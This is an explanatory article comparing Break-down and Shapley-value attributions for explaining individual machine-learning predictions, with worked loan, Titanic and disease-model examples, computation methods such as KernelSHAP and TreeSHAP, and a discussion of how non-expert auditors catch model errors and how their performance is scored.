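# Break-down and Shapley-value attributions as explanations for non-expert auditors of machine-learning predictions

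## What the auditor judges and what both explanations are built from

Break-down and Shapley-value attributions are methods for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model, a program that estimates an outcome for a new case from patterns in past cases. Each method assigns a positive or negative amount of the prediction to every input, such as a loan applicant's debts or a patient's blood values. Break-down adds the inputs one at a time in a single order. Shapley values, which come from game theory, average each input's amount over every possible order. SHAP, a widely used family of methods and software, computes Shapley values for model predictions. Readers usually see either result as a bar chart.

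Developers use such charts to find faults in a model. Another hope is that the charts can help a person who receives one prediction at a time and has to decide whether to accept it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) points out that the European AI Act calls for human oversight in high-stakes applications. However, the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that adding a person to an automated decision process does not in itself produce better outcomes. An explanation might make the person's check more useful, provided that they can make use of the explanation.

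### The task and the people who do it

The model gives a probability, for example a 58% chance that a borrower will default. A threshold turns the probability into a class. With the threshold at 50%, the model predicts "default" for this borrower. The auditor sees the case, the class and perhaps a chart, and judges whether the class matches what later happens. With only two classes, rejecting "default" amounts to predicting "repay". Spotting the model's error and working out the true answer are therefore the same problem, as Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) observe in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*.

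A non-expert auditor is a person without machine-learning training who makes such judgements and may or may not know the domain. The word "auditor" has another sense in the literature. In *XAudit* by Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), the auditor queries a hidden model repeatedly to find out whether the model as a whole has some property, such as sensitivity to an applicant's postcode.

Studies of explanations speak of "users" and mean at least three kinds of people by it:

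- **Laypeople** have training neither in machine learning nor in the domain. In one experiment whose data Berger and colleagues reanalysed, 531 laypeople from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, predicted whether offenders would face another arrest.
- **Domain professionals** know the subject but typically have no machine-learning training. Berger and colleagues' collection also includes dermatologists who judged images of skin lesions.
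- **People trained in machine learning** are easy for researchers to recruit. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, advertised on Twitter and on a technology company's message boards. Of their 26 participants, 73% had often used machine-learning tools or considered themselves experts.

The distinction matters because reading a chart takes knowledge of both data analysis and the subject. A data scientist knows what an average prediction over a dataset is but may know nothing about kidneys, while the reverse is often true of a surgeon. So a result from one group is weak evidence about the others.

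### The averages behind both methods

A feature is one input of the model. The baseline is the model's average prediction over a reference dataset, often its training data. An attribution is the amount, positive or negative, of a prediction that an explanation assigns to a feature. The attributions for one case add up to the prediction minus the baseline.

Both methods calculate these amounts from the same raw material, a set of averages. Write S for some set of features. The subset value v(S) is the model's average prediction when the features in S are fixed at the explained case's values and the others vary as in the data. Staniak and Biecek (2018), in *Explanations of model predictions with live and breakDown packages*, estimate it by overwriting columns:

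v(S) = (1/n) × the sum of the model's predictions for all n rows, after each row has received the explained case's values for S

Suppose the reference dataset holds 1,000 past borrowers and S contains only the level of debt. We replace the debt value in all 1,000 rows with the applicant's, leave the other values unchanged, run the model on the altered rows and average the 1,000 predictions. If S is empty, we replace nothing and the average is the baseline. If S contains every feature, each row becomes a copy of the applicant's, so the average is the applicant's prediction.

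Overwriting lets the other features vary independently of S, so an altered row may combine the applicant's high debt with a spotless payment record, which few heavily indebted people have. The other features can instead vary conditionally on S, which here means averaging only over people with high debt. Staniak and Biecek define the quantity conditionally but estimate it by overwriting.

The running example is an invented loan application. The applicant has high debt (D), a late payment on record (L) and a long-held job (J), and the model uses no other features. All values are in percentage points of default risk.

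| Features fixed at the applicant's values | Subset value |
|---|---|
| none | 20 |
| D | 30 |
| L | 26 |
| J | 18 |
| D and L | 60 |
| D and J | 28 |
| L and J | 24 |
| D, L and J | 58 |

The prediction is 58, which is above the threshold of 50, so the model predicts default. The baseline is 20, so each method has 38 points to divide among debt, late payment and job. Fixing the job subtracts 2 points regardless of which other features are already fixed. Fixing debt adds 10 points to the baseline (30 − 20), but 34 points if the late payment is already fixed (60 − 26). The table does not determine which figure is the effect of debt, and break-down and Shapley values calculate that effect differently.

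### Why neither chart contains the answer

Suppose a second applicant has the same debt, late payment and job. The model gives both applicants a score of 58, and each method produces the same chart for both, because it uses only the model, the reference data and the applicant's features. One applicant then defaults and the other repays. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) uses such a pair of identical loan applications to discuss what it means to rely on a model appropriately. This can happen even when the model is sound. If 58 is accurate as a probability, about 42 of 100 such applicants will repay. The predicted class "default" will be wrong for all of them, and their charts will be identical to those of the applicants who default.

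Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove a formal version of this in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. In their set-up, the explanation is a function of the case's features and the prediction, so it adds no information about the outcome beyond what those two provide. An ideal decision-maker, who knows how features and outcomes are related and always picks the action with the highest expected payoff, therefore does equally well with or without the explanation. Break-down and Shapley values also depend on the model and the reference data, but these are the same for every applicant, so they cannot distinguish those who will default from those who will repay.

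Chen, Feng and colleagues take a different route, using causal diagrams, and conclude that once a person sees the prediction, an explanation derived from the model alone cannot improve their understanding of the model's errors unless they know something about the task. They illustrate this with an alien who sorts texts by topic but understands no human language. Highlighting the word "basketball" teaches the alien that the model connects this string of characters with sport, but the alien still cannot tell whether the connection is correct.

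Charts may still help people despite these proofs. Real auditors do not extract all the information in a row of numbers, and Guo and colleagues allow that an explanation may help them use the information they already have. An auditor may also know something that the model does not, as when a doctor can see the patient. But the auditor has to supply the fact or expectation that makes the chart look wrong.

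### How an auditor could still catch an error

The most obvious warning sign is a chart that gives great weight to something that should not matter. Fok and Weld mention a lung-cancer classifier whose explanation highlights an artefact outside the lung. To see the fault, an auditor must know which features are relevant, as a radiologist does and a layperson mostly does not. Even with that knowledge, the warning sign can mislead. In data on fake hotel reviews that Chen, Feng and colleagues discuss, the word "Chicago" was an important indicator of a fake, because all the hotels were in Chicago and people who invent a stay are less likely to give specifics such as the street. An auditor who rejected those predictions because the reason looked absurd would have rejected good ones.

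A feature can also push a prediction in the wrong direction. If the long-held job raised the applicant's predicted risk, a loan officer would have reason to look again. To notice this, the auditor must know which direction a feature should work in, and laypeople plausibly know this far more often for jobs and debts than for blood values. But many wrong predictions come with credible reasons, and Fok and Weld think that explanations that clearly reveal an error are rare. The loan example is typical in this respect. High debt and a late payment are sensible reasons to expect a default, and the job works in the expected direction, so nobody could tell from the chart that this borrower will repay.

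An auditor can recognize a borderline score without domain knowledge. They only have to know where the threshold lies and that predictions close to it tend to be less certain. The loan prediction, at 58 against a threshold of 50, deserves some doubt, and the auditor can see that from the score without the bars. In the study by Chen, Liao and colleagues, a few participants found a similar signal in the bars, taking a prediction to be unreliable when the features for and against it were evenly balanced. Their charts came from LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model around the case. With Break-down or Shapley values, the same reading can be badly wrong. The bars add up to the score's distance from the baseline, so bars that cancel out put the score near the baseline. In the loan example, that would be a score of about 20, which is 30 points below the threshold.

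Finally, an auditor may doubt a prediction because of what they know about the model's general behavior. Fok and Weld compare this with experienced photographers, who override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know it errs there. Such knowledge comes from seeing many of the model's predictions together with the outcomes, or from training in how models fail. In Chen, Liao and colleagues' study, the participants who raised general limitations of AI mostly had machine-learning experience. A non-expert auditor new to the model has little of this knowledge unless the experiment provides practice cases and feedback.

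Auditors can also judge a prediction without using the chart. One participant in the same study ignored a prediction about a truck driver's income, reasoning that drivers who haul private goods earn quite a lot. People who see no chart can reason the same way, so researchers need a comparison group without charts before they can credit a correct rejection to the explanation.

### How to score an auditor

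Overall accuracy is the share of cases in which the auditor's verdict is correct. It can be misleading because it depends on how many of the predictions in the sample are wrong. If a model is right in 90% of cases, an auditor who accepts every prediction scores 90% on a natural sample. The same auditor scores 50% on a sample that the experimenter has filled half with wrong predictions, and detects no errors in either sample.

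Accuracy mixes two rates according to the make-up of the sample:

accuracy = (share of right predictions × rate of accepting them) + (share of wrong predictions × rate of rejecting them)

Three invented auditors show how much the mixture matters. All figures are percentages.

| Auditor | Accepts right predictions | Rejects wrong predictions | Accuracy, 90% of sample right | Accuracy, 50% of sample right |
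|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100 | 0 | 90 | 50 |
| Trusting | 90 | 20 | 83 | 55 |
| Sceptical | 70 | 60 | 69 | 65 |

The sceptical auditor catches three times as many errors as the trusting one but ranks last on the natural sample. Studies should therefore report separately how often auditors accept right predictions and how often they reject wrong ones. Accepting a wrong prediction is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance.

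Signal detection theory separates how well people tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to the detection of a model's errors. Following them, Berger and colleagues use the two rates to calculate a measure of discrimination, d′, and a separate measure of the general tendency to accept. To get d′, they convert the acceptance rates for right and for wrong predictions into positions on a standard normal curve and subtract the second from the first. The trusting auditor in the table has a d′ of about 0.44 and the sceptical one about 0.78. A d′ of zero would mean no ability to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

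In the ten datasets on which Berger and colleagues tested advice without explanations, people who disagreed with the model switched to its answer in 34% of cases when it was right and about 20% when it was wrong. They were slightly more likely to accept correct advice than incorrect advice, but they usually kept their own judgement.

Separating the measures guards against mistaking a greater willingness to accept predictions for a better ability to find errors. If a chart makes people ten percentage points more likely to accept any prediction, right or wrong, their accuracy rises by 8 points on a sample that is 90% right, even though nobody has become better at finding errors. On a half-wrong sample, their accuracy does not change. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues more generally that accuracy and agreement figures do not show whether a system's design has changed how much evidence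 people require before deciding.

The mix of right and wrong predictions in a sample can also affect how participants behave. Chen, Liao and colleagues showed each participant 10 right and 6 wrong predictions, because a natural sample would have contained too few errors to study over-reliance. Their income model was right in 80.8% of held-out cases but in only 62.5% of those that participants saw. A participant who expects the model's usual accuracy has reason to accept more predictions than such a sample warrants, so some of the over-reliance in experiments with many errors may be a reasonable response to a misleading sample.

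The score also depends partly on chance. An auditor who accepts "default" for both of the identical loan applicants is scored as correct for the one who defaults and over-reliant for the one who doesn't, though the reasoning was the same. Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether the auditor deferred to the model when the model was more likely to be right. That is fairer to the auditor, but it requires estimating how likely both the auditor and the model are to be right.

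## How a Break-down attribution is computed

Break-down starts from the reference data and gives every past borrower the applicant's values, one feature at a time. After each change it averages the model's predictions again, and the difference from the previous average is the contribution of the feature it has just changed. Gosiewska and Biecek (2020), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, write this as a difference of two subset values. If J is the set of features that already have the applicant's values, then

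contribution of feature i after J = v(J with i added) − v(J)

In the loan example, suppose the order is debt, late payment, job. The successive averages are 20, 30, 60 and 58, so debt gets 30 − 20 = +10, the late payment gets 60 − 30 = +30 and the job gets 58 − 60 = −2. These amounts sum to 38, the prediction (58) minus the baseline (20). The sum equals this difference for every model and every order, because each intermediate average is added once and subtracted once. A waterfall chart shows this calculation as bars placed end to end. The debt bar runs from 20 to 30, the late-payment bar from 30 to 60, and the job bar from 60 back to 58.

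If the late payment comes first, the averages are 20, 26, 60 and 58, and the amounts change:

| Order | Debt | Late payment | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| debt, late payment, job | +10 | +30 | −2 |
| late payment, debt, job | +34 | +6 | −2 |

The job gets −2 in every position, so the six possible orders of three features produce only these two sets of amounts. Debt alone raises the average by 10 points and the late payment alone by 6, but together they raise it by 40. The remaining 24 points go to whichever of the two comes later. Two correct Break-down charts of the same prediction can therefore differ so much that the late payment looks three times as important as the debt in one, and the debt looks more than five times as important as the late payment in the other.

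### When the order makes no difference

In a linear model, each feature adds its value times a coefficient to the prediction. Overwriting one column then replaces that feature's average value with the applicant's value and leaves every other term alone. The average prediction changes by

coefficient × (applicant's value − average value)

The set J does not appear in this expression, so the feature gets the same attribution in any position. Suppose every €1,000 of debt adds half a percentage point of risk, the average borrower owes €10,000 and the applicant owes €30,000. Debt then gets +10 percentage points whether it comes first or last.

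Staniak and Biecek considered simply multiplying a feature's coefficient by its value, without subtracting the average. They chose to subtract it because attributions are easier to interpret if they stay the same when the unit or the zero point of a scale changes. The simpler product does not depend on the unit, since the coefficient adjusts, but it does depend on the zero point. For example, a model that uses year of birth would give that feature a very large attribution, while an equivalent model that uses age would give age a modest one. Subtracting the average makes the two attributions equal.

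The order of the features also doesn't matter for any additive model, which sums a separate curve for each feature. Logistic regression, a common model for yes-or-no outcomes, is additive only in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. An increase of 1 in log-odds raises a probability of 10% to about 23%, but one of 50% to about 73%. If the chart shows percentage points, as most people would want, the order can matter even for this simple model.

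### Choosing the order

The number of possible orders grows from six for three features to 479,001,600 for 12, so Staniak and Biecek proposed two greedy searches, which choose the best next step without looking further ahead. The step-up search begins with no feature fixed. It tries each feature, keeps the one whose fixing moves the average farthest from the baseline, and repeats this with the remaining features. The step-down search begins with all features fixed at the applicant's values. It releases the feature whose release moves the average least from the prediction, and continues until every feature varies as in the data. The chart then lists the last feature released at the top and the first at the bottom.

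In the loan example, both searches give the order debt, late payment, job. Step-up starts from the baseline of 20. Fixing debt alone moves the average to 30, fixing the late payment alone moves it to 26, and fixing the job alone moves it to 18, so step-up picks debt first. With debt fixed, adding the late payment moves the average to 60 and adding the job moves it to 28, so the late payment comes next. Step-down releases the job first, because this only moves the average from 58 to 60. It then releases the late payment, because this leaves an average of 30, which is closer to 60 than the 26 left by releasing debt.

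The wording of the 2018 paper partly contradicts its formula, so anyone who programs these searches from it has to watch the notation. The paper refers to a prediction "relaxed" on an index set, and relaxing a feature means letting it vary as in the data, but the formula fixes the features in that set. The paper's account of the intuition also describes the features in the set as varying and those outside it as fixed. The two limiting cases that follow agree with the formula, since the full set gives the applicant's prediction and the empty set gives the baseline.

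The step-up algorithm has a second conflict. Its instruction is to look for a large distance from the baseline, but the paper defines the distance it maximizes as the distance from the prediction. Followed literally, with the index set fixed, the algorithm would start the loan example with the job, since an average of 18 is farthest from the prediction of 58. It would then choose the late payment and finally debt, which reverses the intended order. The version that Staniak and Biecek published in *The R Journal* in December 2018 contains the same conflicts. The source code of their R package breakDown, under the heading *Model Agnostic Approach to Breaking Down of Model Predictions*, resolves both by fixing the chosen features and measuring step-up distances from the baseline.

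When ordering features, the code always compares against the original baseline, even after several features have moved the average away from it. This favours features that push in the same direction as the first one. In Staniak and Biecek's example, a model scores a Portuguese red wine at 5.032 for quality, against an average of 5.613. Alcohol comes first in the step-up order, with −0.318. Citric acid, with +0.144, has the third-longest bar but comes last because fixing it pulls the average back towards the baseline, so a reader who looked only at the top of the chart would miss it.

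A later, simpler rule calculates each feature's single-step effect, which is the change from the baseline when only that feature takes the applicant's value. It sorts the features by the absolute size of this effect and computes the contributions in that order. For the loan, the single-step effects are +10, +6 and −2, so the order is again debt, late payment, job. iBreakDown, the successor to the breakDown package, uses this rule in the function documented as *Model Agnostic Sequential Variable attributions*.

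Users can also set the order themselves by listing the features by name or number, according to *Model Agnostic Instance Level Variable Attributions*, the iBreakDown manual on CRAN. A lender might want one order for all applicants, because the automatic rules depend on each applicant's values and may put debt first for one person and fourth for the next. The first person's debt bar would then show how the average prediction changes when only debt is fixed, while the second person's would show the change after three other features have already been fixed.

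The rules differ in how much computation they need, because each average requires running the model on the whole reference dataset. For 12 features, step-up evaluates 12 candidates in the first round, 11 in the second, and so on down to 1. The counts below exclude the baseline.

| Rule | Averages for 12 features |
|---|---|
| Step-up or step-down search | 12 + 11 + … + 1 = 78 |
| Sorting by single-step effect | 12 to sort + 12 along the order = 24 |
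| Order set by the user | 12 along the order, but iBreakDown computes 24 |

The last row looks odd because iBreakDown calculates the single-step effects before it checks whether the user has supplied an order. The gap between the rules in the number of averages widens as features are added. With 100 features, a greedy search needs 5,050 averages, while the sorting rule needs 200.

The sorting rule also probably applies for most users of DALEX, an R package that collects methods for explaining models. The package's command for explaining single predictions, documented as *Instance Level Parts of the Model Predictions*, runs Break-down through iBreakDown by default, with no joint bars for pairs of features and no preset order. RDocumentation, which hosts manuals for R packages, lists the same default method for a newer release.

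### The first feature need not have the longest bar

Sorting is meant to put the important features at the top. *Step 8. Shapley values and the Break-down plots*, a lesson for students, describes the order as the result of a heuristic for putting the variables with the largest attributions first. The heuristic fails in the loan example. Debt has the largest single-step effect, 10, so it comes first and its bar is only 10 points long. The late payment comes second and gets 30, five times its single-step effect.

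The method produces this result whenever two features reinforce each other. The first feature's bar equals its single-step effect, and the later feature's bar includes its own effect plus whatever the two add jointly. Sorting by single-step effect therefore gives the joint amount to the feature with the smaller single-step effect. If the features overlap instead, the first feature keeps its full single-step effect and the overlap is subtracted from the later one. If debt and the late payment had together raised the average by only 12 points, debt would still have received 10 and the late payment would have received 2.

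Gosiewska and Biecek use an example from the *Titanic* in which even the sign of a contribution depends on the order of the variables. Their model uses only sex, age and ticket class, and it gives a two-year-old boy in second class a 96.4% chance of survival. His sex comes first in both of their charts and contributes −19 percentage points.

| Order | Sex | Ticket class | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| sex, ticket class, age | −19.0 | −6.6 | +81.2 |
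| sex, age, ticket class | −19.0 | +48.0 | +26.6 |

When ticket class comes before age, its attribution describes second-class passengers in general, most of whom were adults, but when it comes after age, its attribution describes a small child in second class. An auditor would therefore take the ticket for a slight disadvantage on the first chart and for the boy's greatest advantage on the second.

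Gosiewska and Biecek propose a way to show this dependence. The software draws random orders, computes a Break-down attribution for each, and marks the range of each feature's contributions on its bar. In the loan example, the job's contribution would not vary, while debt's would range from 10 to 34. Gosiewska and Biecek call this the uncertainty of the explanation, a term that could mislead an auditor because a wide range indicates interactions in the model and does not directly indicate whether the prediction is right.

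### Reasons for using only one order

The simplest reason to use Break-down instead of Shapley values is speed. Staniak and Biecek point out that their search follows a single series of nested sets, while Shapley values average over all such series. Biecek (2018), in *DALEX*, therefore calls Break-down plots "fast approximations of Shapley values". This description is accurate for additive models, where the two methods agree exactly. But Staniak and Biecek concede that for more complex models the contributions can be very different and can even have opposite signs, so "approximation" is too strong a word there.

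Another reason is brevity. Gosiewska and Biecek argue that people usually associate a prediction with only a few variables, so an explanation should begin with the important ones and leave the insignificant ones to the end. Every feature still gets an amount, but the order gives readers a natural place to stop. The plotting function described in *Model Agnostic Explainers for Individual Predictions* (Biecek, 2024) can also limit the number of features in the chart. A shortened chart conceals more when the order is a poor match for the lengths of the bars, and the wine example shows that this can happen.

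Gosiewska and Biecek's remaining reason is that people can read a waterfall chart as a scenario. Each bar of a Break-down chart is the difference between two averages that someone could describe in a sentence. For example, the average risk is 20%, rises to 30% when everyone has this much debt, and rises to 60% when everyone also has a late payment. A Shapley value can't be described this way because it averages the steps of many scenarios.

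This is probably the best argument for Staniak and Biecek's claim that their greedy strategy "produces explanations that are easier to interpret". However, their paper reports no test with users, only worked examples and a comparison of numbers for one wine, which cannot show what a reader understands. A plausible argument against the claim is that a Break-down bar is easy to describe only together with the bars before it. Someone who skips that context and ranks the features by length will conclude that the late payment matters three times as much as the debt, when a different order would have suggested the opposite. Experiments are needed to find out whether the scenario helps more readers than the hidden order misleads.

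### TreeInterpreter: an order set by a decision tree

Like Break-down, TreeInterpreter divides a prediction along one sequence. It works on decision trees and is also called the Saabas method, after its developer. A decision tree sends each case through a series of questions, or splits, until it reaches an end point, or leaf, that holds a prediction. Each point on the path has an average prediction for the training cases that pass through it. TreeInterpreter follows the case from the top of the tree and credits each change in this average to the feature used in the split that caused it. If several splits on the path use the same feature, the method adds up their changes.

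As in Break-down, TreeInterpreter's amounts sum to the prediction minus the baseline, but the tree determines the order of the features, so there is no need to choose one. The averages also differ in meaning. TreeInterpreter compares groups of real training cases separated by a split, which could be people over 60 and everyone else, while Break-down inserts the applicant's exact age into every row. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, and TreeInterpreter averages their amounts as well. Because the trees may split on the features in different orders, the result may mix several orders, with weights that depend on how the trees grew.

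### The consistency objection

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, object that TreeInterpreter can reduce a feature's attribution when the model is changed to depend on that feature more. They call a method consistent if this can't happen. Their example uses two small trees that score a patient's risk of a disease from fever and cough, with the training cases split equally among each tree's four leaves. In Model A, the score is 80 for patients with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else, so the baseline is 20. Model B is the same except that a cough adds 10 points, with or without fever, which raises the baseline to 25.

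Model A splits on fever first. For a patient with both symptoms, the average prediction goes from 20 to 40 and then to 80, so fever gets +20 and cough gets +40. Cough has a stronger effect in Model B, so the tree splits on cough first. For the same patient, the average goes from 25 to 50 and then to 90, so cough gets +25 and fever gets +40. Cough's attribution is 15 points lower in Model B than in Model A, even though its effect is stronger.

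Lundberg and colleagues add that such a method makes it unsafe to compare features even within one explanation. Model B is an example. Cough raises the average by 25 points alone and by 45 when fever is already present, while fever raises it by 20 alone and by 40 when cough is already present. Fever has the longer bar even though cough has the larger effect in either position.

The objection also applies to Break-down with its default order. In Model A, fever and cough both have a single-step effect of 20. If the tie is broken by putting fever first, the chart shows +20 for fever and +40 for cough. In Model B, cough's single-step effect rises to 25, so cough comes first and its bar shrinks from +40 to +25. TreeInterpreter produces the same numbers, also because the change in the model changed the order.

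A fixed order avoids the drop. With fever always first, cough's contribution rises from +40 in Model A to +45 in Model B. In general, if a change to the model increases what a feature adds after every possible set of other features, its bar cannot shrink under a fixed order. But a fixed order does not make the bars in one chart comparable. In Model B with cough always first, fever would still have the longer bar. The bars show steps in a scenario rather than a ranking of features, but readers who don't know this could mistake them for a ranking.

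Lundberg and colleagues also asked 34 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, not selected for knowledge of machine learning, to divide the credit for Model A's 60-point rise in risk between fever and cough. The most common answer was an equal split. Fewer people gave more credit to fever, and fewer still gave more to cough, which is what TreeInterpreter does. The two symptoms play identical roles in this model, so it is the easiest case to judge by intuition. The participants also saw the whole tree, which someone auditing a large model never sees, and they did not read a chart or judge whether a prediction was correct.

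## How a Shapley-value attribution is computed

A Shapley value uses every possible order of the features, so nobody has to choose one. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in the early 1950s to divide the proceeds of cooperation among the players of a game. The players join one at a time, and each is credited with the amount their arrival adds. A player's share is the average of these amounts over all possible orders of arrival. For a prediction, the features are the players, and a feature joins when it is fixed at the applicant's value.

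The loan example has three features and therefore six orders:

| Order | Debt | Late payment | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| debt, late payment, job | +10 | +30 | −2 |
| debt, job, late payment | +10 | +30 | −2 |
| job, debt, late payment | +10 | +30 | −2 |
| late payment, debt, job | +34 | +6 | −2 |
| late payment, job, debt | +34 | +6 | −2 |
| job, late payment, debt | +34 | +6 | −2 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **+22** | **+18** | **−2** |

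The Shapley values add up to 38, as the Break-down amounts do. Both charts use the same model, applicant and averages, but the longest bar is debt in the Shapley chart and the late payment in Break-down's default order (the first row). Debt's step is 10 points in half of the orders and 34 in the other half, so its Shapley value is the average, 22, even though no single order gives that figure.

The average can also surprise someone who has already seen several Break-down charts. In the *Titanic* example of Gosiewska and Biecek, both Break-down charts give the boy's sex −19 percentage points, which looks like a stable result, but SHAP gives it −9. The two charts agree because both put sex first and therefore show the same step. If SHAP used the same averages as the charts, sex must contribute about −4 points on average in the four orders where it comes later.

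### The subset formula

Many orders repeat the same calculation, so the usual formula groups them by the set S of features that come before feature i. With p features in total and |S| features in the set,

Shapley value of i = the sum, over every set S without i, of [ |S|! × (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

The exclamation mark stands for a factorial, for example 3! = 3 × 2 × 1. For debt, the formula has four terms:

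| Features already fixed | Share of orders | Change when debt is added |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2/6 | 30 − 20 = 10 |
| late payment | 1/6 | 60 − 26 = 34 |
| job | 1/6 | 28 − 18 = 10 |
| late payment and job | 2/6 | 58 − 24 = 34 |

The weighted sum is again 22.

Gosiewska and Biecek prove in general, by counting orders, that the formula equals the mean of the Break-down contributions over all p! orders. A feature's Break-down contribution depends on which features come before it but not on their order. The features in S can precede i in |S|! arrangements, and the remaining p − |S| − 1 features can follow it in (p − |S| − 1)! arrangements. There are therefore |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! orders in which exactly the features in S come before i, and i makes the same contribution in all of them. Dividing this number by p! gives the weight in the formula. Every order has exactly one set of features before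 i, so the sum over all sets counts each order once.

The proof assumes that both methods use the same subset values. In that case, a Break-down chart shows one of the p! scenarios that are averaged to give the Shapley values, so software can estimate these values by drawing random orders and averaging the resulting Break-down charts.

### Four properties and what Break-down keeps

Shapley proved that only his method has all four of the properties below, as *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) recounts. Break-down has some of them. How many it has depends on whether the order of the variables is the same for every model and case or is set by an automatic rule.

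| Property | Meaning | Break-down, preset order | Break-down, automatic order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | The attributions add up to the prediction minus the baseline. | keeps | keeps |
| Symmetry | Two features get equal attributions if they add the same amount to every set of other features. | loses | loses |
| Null player | A feature that never changes the average gets zero. | keeps | keeps |
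| Additivity | If a model's output is the sum of two models' outputs, its attributions are the sums of theirs. | keeps | loses |

Staniak and Biecek's printed output for their wine model illustrates the null-player property. They left the wine's true quality score in the data, but the model does not use it, so Break-down gives it an attribution of 0.000.

The disease scores from the previous section show that Break-down loses symmetry. Fever and cough play identical roles in Model A, and each has a Shapley value of 30, but Break-down gives them 20 and 40. Choosing the order automatically also breaks additivity. Model B is the sum of Model A and a small model in which a cough adds 10 points. With fever first in Model A, the Break-down amounts for the two parts add up to 20 for fever and 45 for cough. For Model B, however, the automatic rule puts cough first and gives 40 to fever and 25 to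 cough. The Shapley values for Model B are 30 for fever and 35 for cough, which equal the sums of the Shapley values for its parts.

*Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) describes a family of methods that includes both Shapley values and Break-down with a preset order. Each method assigns a probability to every order and uses these probabilities as weights when averaging the contributions. Equal probabilities produce Shapley values, while a probability of 1 for one order produces Break-down. According to *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, every method in the family satisfies efficiency, the null-player property and linearity, which includes additivity. Symmetry is the only one of Shapley's four properties that is not guaranteed.

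This result conflicts with a claim often made for SHAP. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) argue that efficiency, consistency and a technical condition on missing inputs uniquely determine Shapley values, which makes a separate symmetry requirement redundant. They conclude that every other additive method violates efficiency or consistency. Break-down with a preset order is a counterexample because it satisfies both. The theoretical case for Shapley values over a preset order therefore depends on symmetry.

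Whether symmetry is desirable depends on the features. Equal shares seem fair for fever and cough. But Frye and colleagues, in *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019), point out that symmetry also spreads credit equally over features that are identically informative of the prediction. *Beyond Shapley* (2026) lists a related drawback, that Shapley values may fail to distinguish strongly correlated features. Asymmetric Shapley values drop the symmetry requirement and can favour orders in which causes come before their effects. For example, if losing a job led to the debt, a lender might reasonably want the job loss to come before the debt.

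### What the properties promise an auditor

If a chart shows every bar, efficiency assures an auditor that the bars add up to the whole gap between baseline and prediction. This does not mean that the division is informative, since the contributions from any single order also add up to that gap. Under the null-player property, a feature that the model ignores gets a Shapley value of zero, but a zero does not prove that the model ignores the feature. For example, a feature that adds 10 points in half of the orders and subtracts 10 in the other half also gets zero.

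The properties also do not guarantee correct conclusions about how the model would react to a change. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that any efficient and linear method, including SHAP, can fail to beat random guessing on such questions when the model is moderately flexible, as neural networks are. By the same reasoning, the theorem should cover Break-down with a preset order. In the loan example, +22 for debt does not mean that the risk would fall by 22 points if the applicant repaid it. Someone has to run the model with a lower debt to find out how the risk would change. Bilodeau and colleagues report that such direct, repeated evaluations can outperform complex attribution methods once the question is clear. A ceteris paribus plot does this for a single feature by showing how the prediction for one case changes as that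 feature varies and the rest stay fixed.

All four properties concern the division of the prediction. They hold equally well when the prediction is wrong.

### Computing the values for many features

The number of subsets doubles with each added feature, from eight for three features to 2¹² = 4,096 for 12. The subset formula needs only one average per subset, because all 479 million orders of the 12 features reuse the same averages. With 1,000 rows of reference data, one chart still takes about 4.1 million model predictions, compared with 24,000 for Break-down's sorting rule. Thirty features have more than one billion subsets. Software therefore usually estimates Shapley values or uses a shortcut for a particular type of model.

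The simplest estimate averages the contributions over a random sample of orders. In the loan example, debt gets either 10 or 34 points in each order, so the estimate from 10 random orders has a standard error of about 3.8 points. Debt's true lead over the late payment is only 4 points. About 38% of such samples would rank the late payment first, and about 4% would with 100 orders. The reader cannot detect this error by adding up the bars, because every order's contributions sum to 38 and so does their average.

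Pairing each order with its reverse reduces the error. Debt comes before the late payment in exactly one order of each pair, so in the loan example a single pair gives 22, 18 and −2. Models with more complicated interactions generally need more pairs.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, samples subsets instead of orders and fits a weighted regression to them. It looks for attributions such that, for each sampled set, the baseline plus the attributions of the features in the set comes as close as possible to the subset value. The fit has to match the baseline and the prediction exactly. All other sets receive the weight

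(p − 1) / [ (number of sets with |S| features) × |S| × (p − |S|) ]

With 12 features, a set of one feature has 252 times the weight of a set of six. If the regression includes every subset, its solution is exactly the Shapley values. In practice, the regression uses far fewer subsets, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the estimates then have bias and random variation. The bars still add up exactly because the regression forces them to.

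Which of the two sampling methods is better depends on whether they are compared at equal numbers of samples or equal numbers of evaluations. *Shapley Values* (2025), a study of paired sampling, finds that KernelSHAP's estimates vary considerably more than those from sampled orders for the same number of samples. But with 12 features, a pair of orders takes 24 evaluations of subset values, while a KernelSHAP pair takes two. When these evaluations account for most of the computation, the study favors KernelSHAP. This agrees with Lundberg and Lee's own finding that KernelSHAP needs fewer model evaluations for similar accuracy.

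For decision trees, TreeSHAP computes the values without sampling. To find the value of a subset S, one can send the applicant down the tree. The applicant follows their own branch at a split on a feature in S, and both branches at any other split, with each branch weighted by its share of the training cases. Repeating this for every subset would take exponential time, so the algorithm of Lundberg and colleagues handles all subsets in one pass. At each branch it tracks the proportion of subsets of each size that would reach it, because a subset's size determines its weight in the formula. Shapley values are additive, so the software can then add up the results for separate trees. Lundberg and colleagues report that it takes 0.08 seconds to explain a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10 with 100 features.

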